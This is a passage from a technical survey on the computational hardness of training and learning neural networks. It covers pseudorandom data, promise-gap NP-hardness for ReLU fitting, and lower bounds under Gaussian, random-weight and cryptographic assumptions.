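Fortnow treats a trained model as a polynomial-size circuit and its weights as information built in by training. A leading model has about a trillion weights and takes about a million tokens of input, so the number of weights is roughly the square of the input length. This comparison is loose, because a polynomial describes how size grows with input length, and an actual model has only one size. Similarly, "negligible" describes how an amount shrinks as the seed gets longer, so the theorem gives no figure for a particular generator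 with a 256-bit seed.

Models also have only about a hundred layers, too few for long calculations. Fortnow answers that they can carry out any polynomial-time computation by writing out intermediate steps or running code. But if those steps are hidden, the visible text may not follow a computable distribution. A model could pick two large primes and multiply them in its hidden reasoning, then write the product followed by the factors. Its visible output would follow the distribution that a next-token predictor cannot produce.

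*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such hidden memory adds. A text generator that carries $k$ hidden bits from one token to the next can be replaced by one that has no hidden memory and is about $2^k$ times as large. Ten hidden bits therefore add little, since the replacement is about a thousand times as large, but 256 bits can hold the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator. The paper also shows that a model that can insert tokens anywhere in its text could write the factors first and then put their product in front.

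Fortnow's model fits ordinary pretraining better, because the loss in pretraining depends on the probabilities the network gives to the visible text. Hidden reasoning lets a model produce texts it could not otherwise write, but it does not make someone else's encrypted message easier to predict.

### How much of natural data is like this

The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Individual ciphers can fail. In a 2021 post, Computational Complexity said that machine learning "fails miserably" at breaking cryptography, but on 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If a generator is insecure, some efficient test detects a pattern in its output, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.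 The theorem still applies to secure generators, which exist as long as one-way functions do.

Most text isn't encrypted, and Fortnow's theorem gives no estimate of how much ordinary data is hard in the same way. Loss can't settle this, because a model's remaining loss may come from real randomness or from a pattern that is too hard to find. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows how much larger the loss can be than the data's compressed size. For example, a file might contain a million bits from a pseudorandom generator followed by its 256-bit seed. A compression program that knows the generator can store only the seed and recreate the rest, but every efficient next-token predictor has a loss of about a million bits, almost as high as if the whole file were random.

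Patterns that models cannot learn may also exist outside cryptography. Zou (2026), in *Unlearnable Phases of Matter*, reports that next-token networks fail to learn global properties of certain states of matter in quantum physics that look alike in small regions. Nobody knows how often everyday text, images or scientific measurements contain patterns of this kind. If a better model lowers the loss on some data, part of what looked like chance was learnable, but a loss that stops falling doesn't show that the rest is unlearnable.

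## Does training stay hard when a rough answer is enough?

Engineers stop training when the loss is low enough, and they rarely know whether it is the lowest possible. If accepting a slightly higher loss made training easy on every dataset, the theorems about exact optima would hardly matter in practice, and that would be enough to establish the view that practice solves an easier problem. The views therefore differ first on whether training stays hard when an approximate answer is enough.

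### What a promise gap changes

Suppose a reduction turns logic puzzles into datasets for some network. If a puzzle has a solution, the best possible loss on its dataset is 0, and if it has none, the best loss is at least 0.0001. Now suppose an efficient training algorithm always gets within 0.01 of the best loss. It might return a loss of 0.008 for both kinds of puzzle. We could not then use the loss to tell whether a puzzle has a solution, so the NP-hardness of the puzzles does not rule out such an algorithm.

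Now suppose a better reduction guarantees that the best loss is at least 0.25 whenever the puzzle has no solution. The same algorithm returns at most 0.01 for a solvable puzzle and at least 0.25 for an unsolvable one, so checking whether the loss is below 0.1 shows whether the puzzle has a solution. If the puzzles are NP-hard, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. Because of the gap, the argument applies to every algorithm that always gets within 0.2 of the best loss, so it shows that approximate training is hard as well as exact training.

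A hardness result with a wide gap is stronger because it rules out crude algorithms as well as precise ones. The gap in Perfect-vs-Chance is very wide, and Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem about polynomial activations holds for any fixed gap. But Perfect-vs-Chance concerns short programs and the theorem concerns exact arithmetic in deep networks, so small ReLU networks in ordinary arithmetic need separate theorems.

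### Getting two-thirds of the examples right

The oldest result on approximate training is Judd's. Blum and Rivest report that his loading problem stays NP-complete when the network only has to give the correct output for two-thirds of the examples, and they conclude that even approximate training is intrinsically difficult in the worst case.

If the threshold is 67%, as Honavar reports, this follows from the hardness of storing just three items. Two out of three is only 66.7%, so a network that must get 67% of three items right must get all three right. In these instances, the best weights store either all three items or at most two.

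This is weak evidence about ordinary training. The gap is wide only because there are so few items, and the hard cases still depend on unusual wiring. The three-item argument also doesn't settle whether an algorithm could guarantee 60%.

Blum and Rivest considered two other kinds of approximation, one that allows errors on only one of the two labels and one that allows slightly more hidden neurons than necessary. They thought both were probably hard because they could relate them to other difficult approximation problems, but those problems were not known to be NP-complete.

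### Fitting one neuron

Goel and colleagues proved much stronger results for ReLU networks with squared loss. Their first theorem is about a single ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, w\cdot x)$. When no weights fit the data perfectly, it is NP-hard to find the best weights, or even weights whose loss is anywhere near the minimum in relative terms.

The proof starts from Set Cover. For example, a phone company wants to reach every village with as few masts as possible. Suppose it has four possible sites. Site 1 reaches villages a and b, site 2 reaches c and d, site 3 reaches a and c, and site 4 reaches b and c. The neuron has one weight per site, which should be −1 if the company builds there and 0 if it does not. One further input supplies constants.

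Each village becomes a training example with label 0. On it, the neuron computes 1 plus the weights of the sites that reach the village, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output matches the label only if those weights add up to −1 or less, as they do when the company builds at one of those sites. Each site becomes an example with label 0.1, on which the neuron computes 0.1 plus the site's weight. If the company builds there, the output is 0 instead of 0.1, and the squared error is 0.01.

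Building at sites 1 and 2 gives the weights $(-1,-1,0,0)$. Every village has the right output, and the total error is 0.02. No other weights give a lower total error. A weight closer to zero than −0.1 would avoid part of the 0.01 error, but a village whose sites all had such weights would have an output above 0.7 and an error above 0.49.

The lowest total error is therefore 0.01 times the smallest number of masts. Suppose that either 10 masts are enough or every solution needs at least 50. The lowest error is then either at most 0.1 or at least 0.5. A training algorithm that always got within a factor of four of the lowest error would find a network with error at most 0.4 in the first case and at least 0.5 in the second, so we could use it to determine which case holds.

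It is NP-hard to approximate Set Cover within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of villages, and the same factor carries over to the neuron. Goel and colleagues then start from a harder problem about logic circuits and raise the factor, for $m$ examples with $n$ inputs, to

$$(nm)^{1/\mathrm{poly}(\log\log (nm))}.$$

This factor eventually exceeds any constant, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a loss within a thousand or even a million times the lowest possible loss.

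A relative error can be large even when the absolute error is tiny. If the best loss is one in a million, a loss a thousand times higher is still only one in a thousand, which most engineers would accept. In the mast example, the trivial choice of building at all four sites gives a total error of only 0.04. The theorem does not show that a small absolute error is hard to reach.

### Fitting several neurons

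A perfect fit is easy to find for one ReLU, but Goel and colleagues proved that finding a perfect fit is NP-hard for every fixed number $k \ge 2$ of hidden ReLUs, even when one is guaranteed to exist. Finding a network whose loss is within a given factor of the best is just as hard, because the best loss is 0 and any multiple of 0 is 0.

The proof uses a colouring problem, which for two neurons is Set Splitting, the problem Blum and Rivest also used. Here each element's unit vector has label 1, and the sum of the unit vectors in each listed subset has label 0. The network adds the outputs of two ReLUs, A and B.

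If the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the listed subsets are {1,2} and {1,3}, the split {1} and {2,3} gives A the weights $(1,-1,-1)$ and B the weights $(-1,1,1)$. On element 1, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, which add up to the label. On {1,2}, both weighted sums are 0, so the outputs again add up to the label.

Conversely, any perfect fit gives a split. Each element has label 1, so at least one neuron has a positive weight for it, and we put the element in that neuron's part. If a listed subset lay entirely in one part, that neuron would output a positive number on it, which contradicts the label 0. Goel and colleagues add further examples to stop the network from subtracting one neuron from the other, since subtraction would break this argument.

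### How the running time grows as the error shrinks

To study absolute error, Goel and colleagues limit the length of each neuron's weight vector to 1 and, for a single ReLU, restrict the labels to between −1 and 1. Without such limits, multiplying all the numbers by a constant could make the absolute error arbitrarily large. With the labels restricted, a neuron that always outputs 0 has a loss of at most 1, which gives a sense of scale for $\epsilon$, the allowed excess over the best loss.

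Their algorithm for one ReLU first draws a random sample of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ examples. Because the weights are bounded, the loss on this sample is close to the loss on the whole dataset for every choice of weights, however large the dataset is. The algorithm then tries every way of dividing the sample into active and inactive examples, much as Brand and colleagues' algorithm does.

The running time is $2^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the data. This is polynomial for any fixed $\epsilon$, so in that sense accepting a rough answer makes training one neuron easy. But the exponential factor grows very quickly as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The table shows this factor with all hidden constants set to 1, next to the factor for an improper learner, which may output a predictor that is not a ReLU.

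| Allowed excess loss | Proper learner, $2^{1/\epsilon^2}$ | Improper learner, $2^{1/\epsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34 million | 32 |
| 0.1 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 1,024 |
| 0.05 | $2.6\times10^{120}$ | 1 million |

At a billion steps per second, the proper learner would take a thirtieth of a second to reach an error of 0.2 and forty trillion years to reach 0.1. For $k$ neurons, the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows to about $k^5/\epsilon^2$, which is ten million for ten neurons and an error of 0.1.

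If some weights fit the data perfectly, the exponent is only about $1/\epsilon$ for a fixed number of neurons. Suppose an approximate network's output differs by 0.1 from the best network's. If the best network is exactly right on that example, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.01. If the best network is off by 1, the error can rise from 1 to 1.21, an increase 21 times as large. Reaching the same excess loss on noisy data therefore requires much more accurate weights.

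Goel and colleagues also proved that these exponents are the best possible, under two assumptions. For one ReLU with noisy data, they assumed that it takes exponential time to approximate the Densest $\kappa$-Subgraph problem within any constant factor. The problem is to choose $\kappa$ people from a social network so that as many pairs as possible are friends, and in the hard cases each person has a limited number of friends. Their proof turns a network of $N$ people into a dataset whose best loss changes by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ depending on whether the network contains a close-knit group. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a network of about 100 people, and 0.01 to about 10,000.

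For data that can be fitted perfectly, they assumed Gap-ETH, a gap version of the exponential time hypothesis. Under this assumption, no $2^{o(n)}$-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas on $n$ variables from those in which every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

Both assumptions are now known to be false. The 3-SAT algorithms that refuted ETH in late 2026 decide exactly whether a formula has a solution, so they also distinguish the two cases in Gap-ETH. They also refute the assumption about friends. Counting $N$ yes/no values takes a number of logic gates proportional to $N$, so we can write the question "do some $\kappa$ people share at least $\ell$ friendships?" as a 3-SAT formula whose length is proportional to $N$. The new algorithms answer it in less than exponential time.

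The exact exponents are therefore no longer supported, but weaker assumptions give nearly the same bounds. If approximating the densest group takes time $2^{N^{0.99}}$, the same reduction gives a lower bound of about $2^{(1/\epsilon)^{1.98}}$, which is still around $2^{95}$ for an error of 0.1. P ≠ NP alone rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the data. In the reductions from Set Cover and Set Splitting, the difference in loss between solvable and unsolvable puzzles shrinks only polynomially as the puzzle grows, so such an algorithm could tell them apart in polynomial time.

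### Letting the learner output something else

The right-hand column of the table comes from an algorithm by Goel, Kanade, Klivans and Thaler (2017), which assumes that the inputs as well as the weights have length at most 1. The neuron's weighted sum $z$ then lies between −1 and 1, and a polynomial can approximate the ReLU there. For example,

$$\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 z^2 + \tfrac1{16}$$

is never more than 1/16 from $[z]_+$ on this range. At $z=0.5$ it gives 0.4375 instead of 0.5, and at $z=-1$ it gives 0.0625 instead of 0. A learner that fits a polynomial never has to decide on which examples the neuron is active, and the loss is a convex function of the polynomial's coefficients. Higher degrees give better approximations, and a kernel method avoids having to list all the terms.

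This learner takes time $2^{O(1/\epsilon)}$, while the lower bound for proper learners was $2^{\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)}$. Goel and colleagues described this gap as the first separation between proper and improper learning of a ReLU. The lower bound can no longer rely on its assumption, but the separation needs only a much weaker one. A proper learner as fast as the improper one could approximate the densest group among $N$ people in time $2^{O(\sqrt N)}$. For a million people, that exponent would be about a thousand, whereas the new 3-SAT algorithms barely reduce the exponent below a million. The separation therefore remains plausible.

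Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved a hardness result with a wide promise gap that applies even to improper learners, whose output can take any form, in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise*. For a ReLU, the labels can be 0 and 1, and the hard problem is to distinguish two cases. In the first, some neuron predicts the labels with a tiny loss, say 0.001. In the second, the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the inputs, so no predictor has a loss below 0.25. A learner that always got within a factor of a hundred of the best neuron's loss would distinguish the two cases.

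The hard cases are parity problems in disguise. The parity of 100 bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, depends only on their sum, which is almost always between −30 and 30. The proof matches the parity in that range with a polynomial followed by the activation function. The polynomial's degree grows with the width of the range, not with the number of bits. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the neuron products of the original bits as inputs, which makes the polynomial an ordinary weighted sum. The rare examples outside the range are the label noise.

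Statistical query algorithms need either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers to tell the cases apart, and proving this requires no unproved assumption. For other algorithms, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that it is hard to distinguish random lists of parity equations from lists in which one solution satisfies nearly all the equations.

This does not contradict the fast improper learner, because the weights here can be large, and a weighted sum that ranges over thousands of values needs a polynomial of very high degree. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) studies a milder kind of noise, partly random and partly chosen by an adversary.

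The distribution of the inputs makes a large difference. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm that gets within a constant factor of the best loss for ReLUs and many other activations, if the inputs meet fairly mild conditions. *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas et al., 2022) had already proved a similar guarantee for plain gradient descent on a slightly modified loss. Both results allow an adversary to corrupt the labels, so the hardness of approximating one neuron depends on contrived inputs as well as on bad labels.

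### Why large networks still reach near-zero loss

Large networks commonly fit their training data almost perfectly. Goel and colleagues point out that this is consistent with their theorems, which cover only networks with far fewer neurons than data points.

Near-zero training loss is weak evidence that natural data are easy instances of the training problem. Zhang and colleagues' image network also fitted random labels, so its low loss on real labels reflects its size more than any property of photographs. Training networks barely large enough to fit natural data would give better evidence. Livni and colleagues compared network sizes, but only on artificial labels.

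A squared loss near zero is also certain to be near the optimum, because it cannot be negative. This check doesn't work for large language models. Their training loss stays well above zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how much lower it could go with the same architecture. Their success shows that SGD finds useful weights, but much better weights may exist.

### What would change the picture

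Gap hardness means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed on every dataset to come within a constant factor of the best loss one ReLU can achieve. An algorithm may still come that close on every dataset anyone has collected. Goel and colleagues call the datasets in their proofs pathological and note that their theorems do not rule out efficient algorithms under further assumptions about the data.

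A gap theorem would make a much stronger case that approximate training is hard in practice if it covered a standard architecture, an error that engineers would notice, and datasets in which similar inputs usually have similar labels. An experiment could also strengthen the case by showing that a slow but thorough search regularly finds far lower losses than SGD on real data, in networks too small to fit the data perfectly. That would mean SGD was failing to find good weights that exist.

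The strongest evidence that training gets easier when a rough answer is enough would be an efficient algorithm that, for every dataset, trains a somewhat larger ReLU network to nearly the lowest loss a smaller one can reach. Livni and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer and a squared activation. For ReLUs, a theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues suggests that the algorithm would need limits on the weights. Even with those limits, the known algorithms take time exponential in the number of neurons, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether that can be improved.

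## Does learning stay hard when the inputs and weights are random?

The hard datasets so far mostly come from puzzles, and such datasets may be rare. If learning became easy whenever the data came from an ordinary random source, the theorems would matter little in practice. To test this, theorists usually label random inputs with a target network and ask whether an efficient learner can predict the labels of new inputs. The learner may be improper, meaning that its predictor need not be a network like the target.

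An adversary might choose the input distribution, the target network's weights, both or neither. Livni and colleagues proved, under an average-case assumption, that an adversary who controls both can make every efficient learner fail on targets with one hidden layer. Views differ on what happens when at least one of the two is random.

### Gaussian inputs and chosen weights

Random inputs are usually modeled with the standard Gaussian, where each input is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that such inputs do not make learning easy. Their theorem covers every log-concave distribution, including the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on an interval.

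Their target adds up a hidden subset of the $n$ inputs and passes the sum through a wave, meaning a periodic function. One hidden layer can compute the wave, using two sigmoid neurons for each bump. For example, suppose there are 100 standard Gaussian inputs, the wave is a cosine with period 4, and two subsets of 50 inputs have 25 in common. The 25 inputs that belong to only one subset have a sum with standard deviation 5, which is more than a whole period, so the positions of the two subset sums on the wave are almost independent. The correlation between the two targets is about $10^{-27}$.

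The number of such subsets grows exponentially with $n$, and, as with parities, a single statistical query can correlate noticeably with only a few of the targets. An SQ algorithm with reasonably smooth queries therefore needs exponentially many queries if each answer is only about as accurate as an average over $s^2n$ examples, where $s$ is the steepness of the sigmoids.

Song and colleagues also trained networks on these targets, with 50, 100 or 200 inputs and 50,000 examples. They tried one, two and four hidden layers and several step sizes and batch sizes, and kept the best result. For every number of inputs, the error rose to that of a constant guess at about $s\sqrt n = 5$, so the hard cases begin at sizes that fit on a laptop. If the hidden subset contains half the inputs, as in the proof, the standard deviation of the sum at this point is roughly one period of the wave. With 100 inputs,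 for example, the steepness is 0.5, the period is 8 and the standard deviation is about 7.

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, calculated what gradient descent encounters on similar targets. Suppose the target is $\cos(2\pi\, w^*\!\cdot x)$ with Gaussian inputs, and the model is the same function with adjustable weights $w$. Unless $w$ is near 0 or $-w^*$, the loss is almost exactly

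$$1 - e^{-2\pi^2\|w-w^*\|^2}.$$

At a distance of 0.5 from $w^*$, the loss is 0.99. At a distance of 1, it differs from 1 by about three billionths, and at a distance of 2 by about $5\times10^{-35}$, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 1. Shamir proved that if $w^*$ is long and its direction is random, the gradient at any given point is almost the same for every target. This holds for any periodic function, for smooth input distributions such as mixtures of Gaussians, and for any network trained on the data.

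All these targets oscillate many times over the range of typical inputs, which may be unusual in practice. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, found hard targets without waves or steep neurons. The smallest one is

$$f(x) = \frac{|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2},$$

which four ReLU neurons can compute, two with output weight 1 and two with output weight −1. Changing the sign of $x_1$ changes the sign of $f$, and so does changing the sign of $x_2$. The general version has $k$ relevant inputs and $2^k$ neurons, and changing the sign of any relevant input changes the sign of the output. If one target uses an input that another ignores, the product of the two targets therefore averages exactly zero. With 1,000 inputs, ten of them relevant, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ targets, all uncorrelated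 with one another.

Gradient descent with the squared loss thus needs either extremely accurate gradients or a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. This result holds for every architecture and, unlike the theorem of Song and colleagues, covers gradients averaged over any polynomial number of examples.

The squared loss causes part of the difficulty, because its gradient depends on the labels only through correlations. A learner can use the labels in other ways, for example by squaring them. Because doubling all the inputs doubles the output of any of these targets, a short calculation shows that the average of $y^2x_i^2$ is $1+2/k$ times the average of $y^2$ if input $i$ is relevant, and equal to it otherwise. With ten relevant inputs, the difference is 20%, so a learner with enough examples can identify the relevant inputs one at a time. Goel and colleagues ruled out this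 approach for classification. Their labels are 1 or −1, with probabilities that depend on the target, so the squares are always 1, and their lower bound covers every SQ algorithm.

None of these bounds covers SGD, which can simulate any efficient learner from specially designed initial weights. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional lower bound for SGD would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

### Positive output weights

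The neurons in these targets have output weights of mixed signs and cancel one another, so a target with $k$ relevant inputs is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below $k$. Zhao notes that the lower bounds rely on this cancellation, while several efficient algorithms require nonnegative output weights. When the output weights are positive, every neuron's contribution remains detectable in simple averages.

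*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first algorithm that learns every positive sum of $k$ ReLUs on Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in the number of inputs, $k$ and $1/\epsilon$. Earlier algorithms took longer than polynomial time in $k$ or $1/\epsilon$, or needed the neurons' directions to be well separated.

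Since $\max(0,z) = \frac12 z + \frac12|z|$, the algorithm can estimate the linear part of the target and subtract it, leaving a sum of absolute values $|w_i\cdot x|$ with positive coefficients $\beta_i$. It then picks a random direction $u$ and estimates, from the examples, a matrix proportional to

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,|w_i\cdot u|^{2p}\; w_i w_i^{\top}.$$

Raising the overlaps to the power $2p$ magnifies small differences between them. Suppose $u$ has an overlap of 0.2 with one neuron's direction and 0.1 with the others. With $p=5$, that neuron's term is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as large as any other with the same coefficient, so the main axis of the matrix points almost exactly along that neuron's direction. The algorithm repeats this for many random directions $u$ to get a list of rough candidates. It then improves each candidate, discards those that match no neuron, keeps one from each cluster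 of near-duplicates, and finds the coefficients by linear regression.

In the same month, Zheng (2026) presented a second algorithm in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*. It also allows noisy labels and targets that are only close to a positive sum, although the error may then grow with the cube of the number of neurons.

When the output weights have both signs, the best general algorithms for Gaussian inputs take time exponential in the number of neurons. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, it is still open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists when the labels are exact and the neurons have no biases. Their method cannot settle the question because it uses only averages of the kind covered by the lower bound for mixed signs.

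### Random weights and chosen inputs

Suppose the target's weights are random and the adversary picks the inputs. An algorithm could always ignore the data and output one fixed target, so Shamir considered only algorithms whose predictions stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the inputs. Gradient descent has this property if the data are first whitened, meaning rescaled to vary equally in every direction.

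If such an algorithm can learn one target on every input distribution, it can learn nearly all targets. A neuron with weight 6 on input $x$ gives the same output as a neuron with weight 2 on input $3x$. With many inputs, a matrix replaces the 3 and can turn almost any set of weights into any other. Learning the original target on transformed inputs therefore means learning another target on the original inputs. Under an assumption about logical formulas, some of these targets are hard to learn, so the algorithm must fail on the original target for some input distributions.

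*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) drops the restriction on the algorithm. Its target networks have about $\log^2 n$ hidden ReLU neurons with random weights, drawn for example from a normal or uniform distribution. The output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. An adversary sees the weights before choosing the input distribution. Under the assumption described below, no efficient learner can, for most weights, reach a mean squared error of 0.1 on every input distribution.

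Random weights do little to make learning easier when an adversary who knows them can choose the inputs. If two neurons have weights $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, the input $(1,2)$ gives them weighted sums of 5 and 1, and every other pair of sums comes from some other input. The same is almost always true of random weights, as long as there are no more neurons than input coordinates. The adversary can therefore give the neurons the same sums they would receive in a carefully designed network.

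The assumption concerns random logical formulas whose clauses each have $K$ alternatives. A random formula with many more clauses than variables almost certainly has no solution. Daniely and Vardi assume that, for every constant $c$, there is a clause length $K$ at which no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish random formulas with $n$ variables and $n^c$ clauses from formulas that have a solution.

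Therefore, no property shared by most random networks, such as well-separated weight vectors, can make learning efficient by itself. An explanation based on such a property must also depend on assumptions about the inputs.

### Random inputs and random weights

The outcome changes if the input distribution is fixed before the weights are drawn at random. In that setting, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn typical random networks of any constant depth to any constant accuracy. The inputs can follow any distribution on a sphere, and the algorithm can be SGD on a ReLU network.

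When the weights are random, each neuron's weighted sum on a given input follows a bell curve. Replacing the activation function with a polynomial that is close to it over the typical range of these sums turns the whole network into a polynomial of limited degree that is close to the original. An adversary who knows the weights can choose inputs that produce sums outside this range, where the approximation fails.

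The guarantee has little practical value as a bound on running time. For one hidden layer, an activation with slope at most 1, and an error of 0.1 on outputs of typical size 1, the bound is the network's size raised to a power proportional to $1{,}120^2$, or about 1.25 million. The theorem also suggests that random networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones, because a random network of moderate depth computes something close to a simple polynomial. However, other theorems show that SQ algorithms cannot efficiently learn random networks whose depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs.

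Researchers using methods from statistical physics have studied how closely a learner can match a random network. They assume Gaussian inputs, a one-hidden-layer target whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and roughly as many examples as the target has weights. With too few examples, the best learner does no better than a quadratic approximation to the target. Above a threshold number of examples, a much better solution exists, in which each of the learner's neurons lines up with one of the target's.

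Finding that solution may be hard. In simulations for *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), some algorithms never found it, and the others, including the standard optimiser Adam, needed training time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports that targets are easier to learn if their output weights vary continuously than if they take a few fixed values, but does not rule out exponential time for either. Narrower targets appear easier to learn. For networks much narrower than their input, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) accurately predicts the error that full-batch gradient descent reaches. These are simulations and non-rigorous calculations,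 but they agree with the theorem on random networks in that a rough match to a random target is easy to find and an accurate one may not be.

In the case between chosen and random weights, an adversary chooses the weights and small random perturbations are then added. An earlier algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues learns such targets in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian and the network has one hidden layer. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) proved in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output, if there are pseudorandom generators whose every output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. The hardness therefore does not depend on precisely tuned weights.

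### Hardness from cryptography

No known NP-hardness proof covers unrestricted learners with plenty of data, so theorists rely on cryptography there.

Kearns and Valiant introduced the argument in the late 1980s. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt messages with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read them. An attacker can therefore make any number of training examples by encrypting random bits and labelling each result with the original bit. A small network with the private key in its weights can predict these labels perfectly, but an efficient learner that predicted new labels better than chance would break the system.

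Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2006 that even very simple networks can be hard to learn. Their proof uses a cryptosystem whose decryption step only checks whether a point lies on the correct side of each of several flat boundaries, as Blum and Rivest's network does with two. The number of boundaries grows as a small power of the number of inputs.

The inputs in these proofs are encrypted messages, which look nothing like Gaussian noise. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) extends the hardness to Gaussian inputs. The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices. A lattice consists of all the integer combinations of some given vectors. For example, $(3,1)$ and $(4,1)$ generate a lattice that contains $(4,1)-(3,1)=(1,0)$, which is much shorter than either. Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but in hundreds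 of dimensions no known efficient algorithm can even estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor. This estimation problem is called GapSVP, and much of modern cryptography depends on its difficulty.

The examples that link lattices to learning have the form

$$z = \gamma\, w\cdot x + \text{noise} \pmod 1,$$

where $x$ is Gaussian, $w$ is a random hidden direction, and taking the result modulo 1 keeps only the fractional part. Earlier work had shown that any efficient method for distinguishing such values from random numbers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP. Li and colleagues turn the labels into a zigzag wave along the direction $w$, which one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute exactly on any bounded interval. With $d$ inputs, the number of neurons has to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$, which is about 300 for 10,000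 inputs. An efficient learner that did even slightly better than a constant guess would solve GapSVP.

Unlike the NP-hardness reductions, this one makes typical instances hard, because an algorithm that succeeds on typical directions $w$ would solve GapSVP for every lattice. The result depends on a little noise in the labels. If the noise is exponentially small, a classic lattice algorithm can recover $w$ for some wave-shaped targets, much as Gaussian elimination recovers a parity from exact labels.

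Learning is hard in this example even though the inputs and the direction are both random, whereas typical networks with independent random weights are easy to learn approximately. The difference is that all the neurons in a wave share one direction and have evenly spaced biases, a pattern that independent random weights almost never produce.

### One-way functions and learning on average

Each of these proofs relies on a particular problem being hard. More generally, learning can be hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are quick to compute but hard to invert.

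If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use them to build a family of functions, each specified by a random key, whose values no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Neural networks can compute every function in the family. So there are easily sampled distributions of targets and inputs for which learning a typical target from typical inputs is hard.

The converse is also true. Suppose an efficient program tosses coins to pick a target and some inputs, then computes the labels. If there are no one-way functions, some efficient algorithm can take a dataset and draw at random from the coin tosses that could have produced it. Those tosses specify a target that fits the data, and the learner uses that target to predict the next label. If 1,000 tosses determine the target, the labels can reveal at most 1,000 bits about it, and each expected mistake accounts for at least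 two of those bits. The learner therefore makes at most 500 mistakes on average, which is 1% of a sequence of 50,000 yes/no labels.

Versions of this argument from the early 1990s assume that the learner knows the program. Hirahara and Nanashima have since extended it to learners that don't know the program. Their 2026 paper on the length of short programs, discussed above, gives another problem that is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

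Even if NP problems are hard on typical instances, one-way functions might not exist, and then learning from data generated by an efficient program would be feasible on average. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that nobody knows whether we are in this situation. They add that the general theory covers very rich classes of targets, and that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

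Natural data might be easier to learn from because nature can only do a limited amount of computation. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind. A single algorithm learns any class of limited richness when the inputs come from an unknown process that some program can simulate efficiently, even if each input depends on all the earlier ones. But the algorithm calls a subroutine that finds a function in the class that fits the data perfectly. For neural networks, that is the training problem, so the theorem removes a statistical obstacle but not the computational one.

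### Which assumptions still stand

The table lists the results by who chooses what, with the assumption that each one needs.

| Inputs | Target's weights | Target | Learning is | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Chosen | One hidden layer | Hard | Lattice problems or random formulas are hard |
| Gaussian | Chosen, both signs | One hidden layer | Hard for gradient descent with squared loss | None |
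| Gaussian | Chosen, both signs | One hidden layer, slightly noisy labels | Hard | GapSVP is hard |
| Gaussian | Chosen, positive output weights | One hidden layer | Easy | None |
| Gaussian | Chosen, then perturbed | Two hidden layers, ReLU output | Hard | Certain simple pseudorandom generators exist |
| Chosen after the weights | Random | One hidden layer, clipped output | Hard | Random formulas are hard |
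| Chosen before the weights | Random | Constant depth | Easy to constant accuracy | None |

The lower bounds for gradient descent and SQ algorithms are unconditional, so no future algorithm can overturn them. The assumptions about random formulas and pseudorandom generators could still be true even though 3-SAT algorithms refuted ETH in late 2026, because those assumptions rule out only polynomial-time algorithms and the 3-SAT algorithms take much longer.

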